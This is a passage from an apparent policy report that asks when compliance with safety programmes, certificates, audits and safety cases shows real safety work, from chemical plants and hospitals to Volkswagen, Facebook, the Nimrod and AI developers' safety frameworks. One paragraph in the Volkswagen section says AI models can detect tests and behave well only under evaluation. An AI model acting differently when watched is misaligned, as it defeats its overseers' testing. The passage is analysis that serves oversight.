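The association later changed the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply to King and Lenox that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed independent certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

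Outside certification changed what outsiders could infer from membership, because a company could no longer qualify on its own word. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes that, like the old version, lack certification and penalties. But certification helps outsiders only if companies that neglect the work have trouble getting certified, and evidence from two international standards suggests that this varies.

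### Certificates for safety and for environmental management

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and ISO 45001 has since replaced it. To be certified, a workplace had to satisfy an outside auditor that it had the required procedures, such as one for identifying hazards. The standard didn't set a maximum number of injuries, so it was unclear whether certified workplaces were any safer.

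Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested whether certified workplaces are safer, using records from some of the world's largest certification companies and Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual American workplaces. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. A buyer who preferred certified suppliers would therefore have chosen safer ones on average, even though the certificate covered only procedures.

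The selection probably reflects a real difference in cost, since a workplace that already controls its hazards has less to change before an audit. But certified workplaces may differ from others only in past performance, not in motive. A factory may have few injuries because its owner cares about the workers or because its insurer charges a lot for each claim, and the certificate doesn't show which.

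Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety improved after certification, as did sales growth, labour productivity and profits, in a sample of 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger at companies with more complex and more tightly connected operations. The breadth of these improvements makes me doubt a little that certification caused them, because a company that improves in so many ways at once may simply have hired better managers, who then also decided to get certified.

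Neither study shows what would happen if a law required the certificate. The 20% reduction comes from workplaces that wanted to be certified, and reluctant ones might benefit less. A legal requirement would also end selection, because workplaces would no longer choose whether to be certified.

Evidence on ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management, gives some idea of how reluctant participants behave. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared certified plants by how thoroughly they had implemented the standard. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, plants that had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their environmental management systems did not differ significantly in environmental performance from plants that had never adopted the standard.

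All of these plants held the same certificate, including the ones that had stopped keeping their systems up to date. Suppose thorough plants emit 70 units of pollution, and both careless certified plants and uncertified ones emit 100. If half of the certified plants are careless, certified plants average 85, so a buyer can still learn something from the certificate. If four-fifths are careless, the average is 94, and the buyer might as well ignore it. A legal requirement would probably raise the careless share, because it would bring in plants that had seen no reason to get certified.

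### When companies keep their promises

Careless and thorough plants can make the same promise, so it would help outsiders to know when companies tend to keep such promises. Short and Toffel (2010) studied this in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, using American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some facilities had committed to finding and correcting their own violations.

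Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of penalties. Monitoring after a promise is made helps regulators discover whether it was broken, whatever the motive for making it. A threat beforehand draws promises from companies that would not have volunteered them, so the average promise is less reliable, much as Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts.

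Safety frameworks that AI developers published before any law required them are closer to voluntary promises than the ones developers publish now. California also requires the promise without routine checks, and the promise is the less helpful of the two.

Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is a limited tool for reforming struggling organisations and can't replace ordinary enforcement. The result is more encouraging for outsiders, because a facility's past compliance predicted whether it would keep its commitments, which the commitments alone did not. Outsiders can use this only where someone has checked past compliance, and the AI laws are too new to have produced much of a record.

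### Surgical checklists in Ontario

Hospitals provide an example of a practice that did well in early studies but seemed to do little once almost all of them had to show that they were using it. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through together at set points in an operation, for example to confirm that they have the right patient. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) cites the WHO's own 2009 study, in which the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and the death rate in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced the checklist.

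From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the share of operations in which they used a checklist. Only the reporting was compulsory, but every hospital in the study had introduced a checklist by September. More than a third started in April, the first month the published figures covered.

Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before the checklist with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found a risk of death of 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and a risk of complications of 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a worthwhile fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the WHO study. In children's surgery in Ontario, the complication rate was 4.08% before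 the checklist and 4.12% after.

The published figures gave patients little basis for comparing hospitals, which is a pooling outcome whether or not the reports were true. Province-wide, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations in every period after June 2010. In the first half of 2013, almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%, and the lowest reported 91.6%.

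Urbach and colleagues also used the date of adoption as a sign of enthusiasm, assuming that keener hospitals would have started earlier. The effect of the checklist was about the same whether a hospital started before, around or after April 2010, whereas a signalling theorist might have expected the early adopters to do better because they acted before public reporting began. This is only a rough test of enthusiasm, since some early adopters may just have wanted to have the checklist in place before the deadline.

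### Reported use and real use

In an editorial accompanying the study, Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, questioned the hospitals' figures and doubted that they were really using the checklist in all their operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarised his editorial. The journal later published letters under the title *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Robblee, Weiser and colleagues, 2014), one of which took up Leape's point about diligence. The correspondents included Atul Gawande and Alex Haynes, who had helped to develop and test the checklist and so had a stake in its reputation.

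Urbach and colleagues cite evidence from a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, but staff completed all of it in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients who had surgery before the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose checklist was complete, but no lower for those whose checklist was partly filled in or not used.

Crediting the checklist with the whole 77% would be a mistake, because the patients with incomplete checklists were probably in more danger to begin with. A team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death may skip the form. Urbach and colleagues think this selection effect explains much of the bad result for these patients. The same problem could arise with AI developers if they complete their paperwork most carefully for the models that worry them least.

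The disappointing results in Ontario have possible explanations besides poor use of the checklist. The early studies compared outcomes before and after its introduction without a control group, and staff who knew that researchers were watching may have been more careful. Hospitals that saw improvements were also more likely to publish them. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the WHO's study, the studies that found large effects had combined the checklist with team training or with a much broader set of checks. Ontario didn't require formal team training before public reporting began, although almost all its hospitals ran some kind of educational programme.

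Places that put more work into introducing the surgical safety checklist have reported better results. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a twelve-part programme in South Carolina in which each participating hospital formed a team of clinicians and executives to lead the change. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* reports a resulting 22% fall in mortality and contrasts the programme with Ontario's quick introduction of the checklist, which had little organised support. But hospitals in South Carolina could choose whether to take part, so part of the difference may come from the kind of hospital that volunteers.

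Scotland is a better test, because its national patient safety programme introduced the checklist in all acute surgical hospitals. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review that covers the Scottish results, reports that mortality among surgical patients fell by 36.6% in relative terms. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement, so general progress in medicine is unlikely to explain all of the fall. But the checklist was one part of a larger programme, and its share of the improvement is unknown. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a wider review of 25 studies, found that the checklist didn't consistently reduce adverse events after surgery.

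Scotland's experience suggests that a practice can help patients even when every hospital has to adopt it. But knowing that a hospital had adopted it wouldn't have helped a patient choose between two Scottish hospitals. The patient would have needed to know how often each team really stopped and talked through the checklist, and someone would have had to watch operations to find out.

### What separated the informative programmes from the rest

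Workplaces with the OHSAS certificate were safer than those without it, but neither a state-mandated pollution plan nor a reported checklist rate in Ontario distinguished better performers from worse ones. One obvious difference is that the certificate was voluntary.

Making a safety programme optional isn't enough for participation to show which companies invest in safety. Any company in the trade association could claim to follow Responsible Care's codes, and this was no harder for a careless company than for a careful one. OHSAS certification required an outside auditor who could refuse, so it was harder to get for a workplace with a lot to fix. ISO 14001 also had outside auditors, but they certified plants that had put little into their systems. An auditor who confirms that a procedure exists can fail to notice that the company doesn't use it.

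King and Lenox think an industry programme needs "informed outsiders" to impose penalties. Their favourable example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to regulate themselves. Twice, the Institute gave the federal nuclear regulator its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. A careless operator therefore risked more by belonging to the Institute than a careless chemical company did by joining Responsible Care.

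These few programmes differ in industry, decade and type of harm as well as in design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of an outside audit or a penalty. Researchers could evaluate them only because someone had counted injuries, deaths or pounds of toxic chemicals separately from the paperwork. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many others.

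## Cases from other industries in which required checks were passed without the safety they stood for

Detailed investigations of single cases show more clearly than averages over thousands of plants how a firm can pass a check without doing the work behind it. The averages can show only that careless firms hold the same certificates as careful ones. Volkswagen sold cars that detected when they were undergoing an official emissions test. Facebook passed outside assessments of its privacy programme during the years of its worst privacy scandal. The British defence ministry accepted a document declaring an aircraft safe, and the aircraft later caught fire in mid-air.

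### Volkswagen: a test whose conditions were known

Before a new car can be sold in the United States, its manufacturer must certify that it meets federal pollution limits and then obtain a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In the official test, the car drives in place on a set of rollers called a dynamometer while instruments measure its exhaust. One of the limits covers nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and harm the lungs.

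Volkswagen and its sister brands Audi and Porsche installed software in some diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. It used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, gave a range of 10 to 40 times the limit and reported that nearly half a million cars in the United States were affected. Because every car on sale had an emissions certificate, the certificate could not help buyers identify cleaner cars.

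Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that in 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled charges very similar to those Volkswagen later faced, for more than a billion dollars. Their trucks had passed the federal tests but emitted up to three times the legal limit on the highway. The article says manufacturers can beat dynamometer tests partly because the tests are predictable. The official test was still predictable enough for Volkswagen to beat it with cars from the 2009 model year onwards. The earlier settlement evidently didn't deter the company either, perhaps because it thought nobody would check.

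In 2014, researchers with no official role in certifying cars measured what Volkswagen diesels emitted in ordinary use. They were from West Virginia University and worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they found too much nitrogen oxide from both older and newer models, which used different cleaning technology. Their results led the EPA and California to investigate. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat the emissions tests, after the regulators made clear that they would not certify its next diesels without an explanation. In January 2017 the Justice Department announced that the company would plead guilty to criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of what it was spending to repair and buy back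 cars.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) told all manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to its own testing to find software that lowers emissions only during a test. Repeating the old test would have given the same passing result, even in a second laboratory with honest staff and perfect instruments. The random re-checks in Gujarat worked because they caught auditors who wrote down false readings. They would not have caught Volkswagen, because its test readings were true.

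This limits what anyone could learn by repeating an AI developer's published safety tests. Repeating them would show whether the developer reported its results honestly. But a developer that knows the questions in advance could train its model to refuse exactly those, and the model might still help with the same weapon if someone described it differently. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and one that has learned to behave well under test conditions may behave differently elsewhere. An evaluator who writes new questions and keeps them private until the test comes closer to what the West Virginia researchers did.

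### Facebook: a privacy programme under federal order

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others have it. The order that ended the case became final in 2012 and required Facebook to set up a comprehensive privacy programme, test it and adjust it based on the results. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011), Facebook also had to obtain an assessment from an independent professional within 180 days, and then every other year for twenty years. The FTC (2012) told a member of the public who wanted a fine that it could not impose one for the original conduct, but that Facebook would face penalties if it broke the order.

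The first assessment covered the six months to February 2013. Facebook (2013) told the agency it was pleased that the assessor had found the programme "operating effectively" throughout. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm Facebook paid for this work, reached much the same conclusion for the two years to February 2017.

In December 2015, during those two years, Facebook learned that outsiders had misused its users' data, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had used another company's app to collect the data of up to 87 million people. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2018, and an outsider who had read every assessment up to then would have had no reason to expect it.

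In July 2019 the US government filed a complaint alleging that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged violations: misrepresenting how far users could control the privacy of their data, misrepresenting what the company made available to third parties, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The assessors had approved that programme. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, 5,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's AI law.

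The new order, which the FTC (2019) announced with the penalty, changed the required practice in several places:

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Review of products | A general programme to assess privacy risks | A privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, with the decision documented |
| Who answers for it | The company | Mark Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers certify compliance every quarter, and a false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties |
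| Who can remove the compliance officers | No special protection | Only a privacy committee of the board, not Zuckerberg |
| Outside assessor | A qualified, independent professional | The same, but the assessor must rely on its own fact-gathering and sampling |

The last row shows that the agency demanded independent fact-gathering, probably because the earlier assessors had relied too much on what Facebook's managers told them. An assessor who asks whether a company has a procedure for supervising app developers, and sees a document describing one, can honestly report that the control exists. To discover what Cambridge Analytica was doing, an assessor would have had to trace some of the data after it left Facebook.

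The compulsory product review is the closest precedent for obliging an AI developer to review a model before release. Whether it has made Facebook, now called Meta, more careful is still disputed. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully. Two of the allegations, according to The Record, were that the company misrepresented how much private data app developers could access and misled parents about who could contact their children on its Messenger Kids app. The agency also said the assessor working under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta's spokesperson called the allegations "without merit".

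If the agency's description is right, the redesigned assessment was more informative than the old one, because the assessor reported problems that the company may not have wanted on record. It would also follow that seven years of assessments, a $5 billion penalty and a chief executive's signature had not been enough to produce a sound programme.

No court has yet decided whether the 2023 allegations are true. The dispute has been about whether the FTC may reopen the settlement to add restrictions, such as limits on profiting from minors' data. A federal appeals court refused to halt the proceedings in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024), but Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) describes a later ruling that let Meta's challenge go ahead. *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer was still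 arguing at a hearing on 12 November 2026 that only the court, not the agency, has authority over the settlement. By then, customers had waited three and a half years to learn whether the allegations were true.

In September 2026, in a New Mexico case over the original scandal, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders, on privacy and other policies, were misleading. In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). Meta argued that the state had not proved that any consumer was misled, and it intends to appeal. IBTimes UK reports that the judge relied heavily on Zuckerberg's internal messages, including one suggesting that Facebook give users a chance to change their privacy settings "but obviously don't encourage it". Such messages are much better evidence of a company's priorities than an assessor's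 certificate, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit.

In another recent case, Meta settled with 29 states in August 2026 over alleged harms to children, without admitting liability. The agreement also resolved some claims about Cambridge Analytica. Meta and a committee of the states will select the auditor together, and the auditor will publish summaries of its reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026). Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026) adds that the auditor will have broad access to company information and be able to contact the states' attorneys general directly. Illinois does not require joint selection or direct contact with the state for its audits of AI developers.

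### The Nimrod: a safety case nobody needed to believe was false

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

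The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. British regulations had made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the defence ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

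According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. BAE Systems left 40% of its listed hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire risk from the hot pipe. The project team later rated that risk "Tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports.

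Haddon-Cave traces much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if the fleet had had a one-in-forty chance each year of losing an aircraft this way, it would still have had a 47% chance of getting through 30 years without a loss. There was also a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod while the safety case was still unfinished.

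The people who knew the Nimrod aircraft best had no part in its safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that none of the aircrew or engineers at the aircraft's home base had been involved, and that very few knew the safety case existed. The ministry signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

This safety case could have failed without anyone believing the aircraft was dangerous and hiding it, but there was some deceit about the paperwork. The inquiry found that BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression at handover meetings that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team had paid for the reports and could have discovered the open hazards by reading them. BAE Systems (2009) responded that it deeply regretted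 the loss of life and had already applied the lessons from the mistakes in its safety review.

Audits of railway safety cases had the same weakness. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who complained to an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice. They checked whether a company was following its own accepted safety case and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An auditor in Illinois who checks whether an AI developer has followed the plan it wrote could easily do the same.

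Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, give front-line staff a major role and rename them "risk cases", so that writers would ask what could go wrong instead of assuming nothing would. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), and created an independent authority to regulate military aviation.

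An AI developer that has released ten models without a disaster may likewise expect the eleventh to be "safe anyway". The European code of practice allows for this by excusing a model from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This may avoid a lot of pointless testing, but an error in the first assessment can carry over unexamined into the ones that rely on it, and a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

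### Deliberate gaming and sincere but empty compliance

Volkswagen's software had no purpose except to beat the test, so the company's hollow compliance was deliberate. Most of the people who produced the Nimrod's safety case seem to have believed its claims about the aircraft. Facebook is harder to classify because the company knew about the misuse of data by the end of 2015, but its privacy staff may have believed in their programme and its assessors may have believed in their reports. In a large company, some departments can know that the compliance is hollow while others believe in it.

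| | Volkswagen | Facebook | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Those at the company responsible for the software | The company knew of the data misuse; how much the assessors knew is unclear | BAE Systems knew that its work was unfinished; apparently nobody had grasped the fire risk |
| What outsiders saw | A certificate that every car had | Favourable assessments | Almost nothing |
| A check that could have exposed it | Measuring exhaust on the road | Tracing what apps did with users' data | Counting the open hazards, or asking the ground crew |
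| What did expose it | University researchers | A whistleblower | A fatal fire and a public inquiry |

The difference affects which remedies can work. A company that games a test on purpose weighs what it saves against the chance of being caught, so heavier penalties and less predictable tests give it a reason to stop. A larger fine for a false safety case would have had little effect on a project team that sincerely believed the aircraft was safe, though it might have made BAE Systems more candid about the open hazards. California's law excuses false statements about catastrophic risk that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A court might well decide that signing off unread reports is not reasonable, but the developer's sincerity would make the case harder to bring.

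The Nimrod case also makes it harder to tell committed developers from image-driven ones. The earlier review examples assumed that a committed developer does an honest review because it wants to know the results. The Nimrod's owners had strong reason to want to know, since their own colleagues flew in it, but they still produced a hollow document. Hollow compliance at an AI developer is therefore evidence of poor safety work, but weaker evidence about motive. Overconfidence, a shortage of staff or a reorganisation could produce the same document. In the Nimrod's case, the defence ministry was cutting costs heavily while the safety case was under way.

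In these cases, the useful evidence was outside the summary that said everything was in order. Someone with no expertise in aircraft could have seen that work was unfinished by counting the unresolved hazards on the Nimrod's hazard list. A reader of an AI developer's risk report could similarly ask how many of the identified risks remain unresolved, who agreed to accept them, and whether the engineers who built and tested the model recognise the report as a description of their work. At Volkswagen and Facebook, the documents themselves revealed little, so outsiders had to compare them with evidence the company didn't control, such as tests of a car on a public road or the testimony of a former employee.

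### Accidents that didn't happen

All three cases are famous because something went badly wrong. When a review finds a fuel leak and engineers fix it, there is no inquiry and usually no news story. There is also usually no story when a manufacturer decides not to build a cheating device because it fears the emissions test. Evidence from random workplace inspections shows that required checks sometimes work, which someone who looked only at Volkswagen, the Nimrod and disasters such as Boeing's 737 MAX crashes would miss.

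Inquiries can also make an ordinary feature look like a warning sign. Haddon-Cave criticises the use of outside consultants to write safety cases, but he also says that military project teams did this routinely. Suppose consultants wrote 90 of every 100 safety cases, and nine of their 90 were hollow, as was one of the other ten. An inquiry into one of the hollow cases would have a 90% chance of finding that consultants had written it, even though their work was hollow no more often than anyone else's. His view may well be right, since he also had expert testimony from the railways, but the crash alone can't establish it. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of safety cases, including those for aircraft that never crashed.

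## Counts and ratings of compliance by AI companies

By the end of 2025, at least twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, few enough for researchers to read them all. Other researchers have scored how well companies kept voluntary promises, graded their overall safety work, or tested their models. Most of these measurements rely on what the companies choose to publish.

### What the frameworks promise

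The simplest method is to count which topics each framework covers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that all twelve frameworks cover accountability and how the company will update its policy. Nine set out conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight for halting development. Topics that all twelve cover don't help an outsider tell the companies apart, and a loosely worded condition for halting counts the same as a strict one.

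Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded how strong and detailed the commitments were. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that "may consider" an action scored lower than one that said it would take it. The overall score gives equal weight to finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

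Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set an aspirational standard, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low scores overall. The best individual provisions were in governance, where a company that adopted the strongest provision found anywhere for each criterion would score 75%, although the median was 20%. Almost every company scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

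The overall score obscures how companies compare in individual categories. xAI got 5% for risk treatment and Anthropic got 41%, but both got 21% for risk analysis. An outsider who cared mostly about clear danger thresholds would therefore have had no reason to prefer either company.

One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The final scores therefore don't show how often two people working separately would have agreed, and Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI deserves little weight. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

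### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It covers much more than frameworks, including outside testing, whistleblower protection and the behaviour of the models. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed all nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

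No company got better than a C+. The scale works like an American grade point average, where a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 too low for a C+, so it got a C, though one passage in the text still calls it a C+. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed or whether, for example, an average of 2 came from a 3 and a 1.

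Google DeepMind objected in 2025 that its safety work went well beyond what an edition of the Index captured. The institute largely concedes this, saying that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It left out companies' spending on protecting model weights from theft because they rarely disclose it.

Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. A developer committed to safety might decline to do either.

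The table shows the five companies in the July edition that have published frameworks.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C (2.01) |
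| Meta | 21% | C− | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 16% | D | D | F (0.65) |

The two rankings of frameworks differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. Two unrelated rankings of five companies would match this closely about 4% of the time, so the ratings probably reflect real differences between the documents. But SaferAI gave the institute its evidence and its list of indicators, so the second rating is only partly independent of the first.

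### Whether California's law changed the differences

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December, a month before SB 53 took effect. It gave Anthropic a C+ (below 2.7) and the lowest of these five companies a D (at least 1.0), so the gap between them was less than 1.7 points. By the following July the gap was about 2.0 points, because xAI's rating fell while Anthropic's stayed the same.

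The law probably had little to do with it. The July edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey. The panel also had a new member.

SB 53 also did not create most of the frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in November, in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, that the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled that year. For OpenAI and xAI, the institute graded versions from April and August 2025, before Governor Newsom signed the law. The versions it graded for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta included new ones from the spring of 2026, when the European rules also applied. Because so much changed at once, the grades can't isolate the law's effect, though they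 give no sign that it made the companies more alike in its first five months.

Having a framework is weak evidence of a company's commitment to safety. The five companies with one are all American-owned, and the four without are Chinese or French. Two of those four, Z.ai and Mistral, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Their failure to do so is a little more informative than DeepSeek's lack of a framework, because DeepSeek signed a Chinese set of safety commitments but not the Seoul ones.

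Anthropic now has both an older voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which uses thresholds close to those in the Californian statute. If other developers also separated their required commitments from their voluntary ones, an outsider could ignore the required commitments and compare the voluntary ones, although the voluntary ones are also easier to weaken.

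### Documents that change after the rating

Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score to a policy that Anthropic replaced soon afterwards, in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly on the grounds that the danger depends on what all developers do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar commitments. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

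*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how easily a reader could notice such changes. Zhu collected every available version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next, across twelve revisions. About 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies usually publish some account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, but 64% of the material changes were missing from the account or mentioned only vaguely, and 30% were missing entirely. Companies omitted or vaguely described 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

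These figures need some caution. A Claude AI model did the first round of coding and the repeat runs that tested its consistency, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu personally checked 244 of the 710 results in detail, and no other person coded them independently.

Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each revision of its voluntary policy since version 2.2, showing every change, including those that weakened the policy. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change within 30 days, but not to list what changed.

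A marked-up comparison comes close to what signalling theory recommends. It takes a few minutes to produce, but a company hoping that nobody will notice a broken promise has much more to lose by publishing it than a company with nothing to hide. Publishing one shows candour rather than commitment to safety, since a company can openly abandon a promise. Outsiders still have good reason to ask why a developer won't publish one.

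### Promises to the White House

Ratings of documents don't show whether companies do what they promised. In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had carried out eight voluntary commitments, which companies began making to the White House in 2023. The commitments included testing models before release and marking AI-generated content. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring rubric for each one.

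The 16 companies' average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with about 13%. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them got zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. For most commitments, that is a fair reason to doubt that the company complied, because a company that had tested a model or built a watermark would usually want people to know. But companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, so some of the 11 may have had excellent security and others almost none. The average score for security, the lowest in the study, is therefore the least informative about what companies do.

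### An audit that never appears

Outsiders have been unable to interpret missing evidence of compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote must have the tools independently audited each year for racial and gender bias, post a summary of the audit online, and tell applicants about the tools.

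In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The missing audits and notices may not be violations, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this definition.

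The other 373 employers could therefore include some that use no such tool, some that use one but say the law doesn't apply to them because a manager makes the real decision, and some that are breaking the law. The investigators would have found 18 audits whether these groups numbered, for example, 300, 60 and 13 or 50, 200 and 123. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer obeyed the law or broke it.

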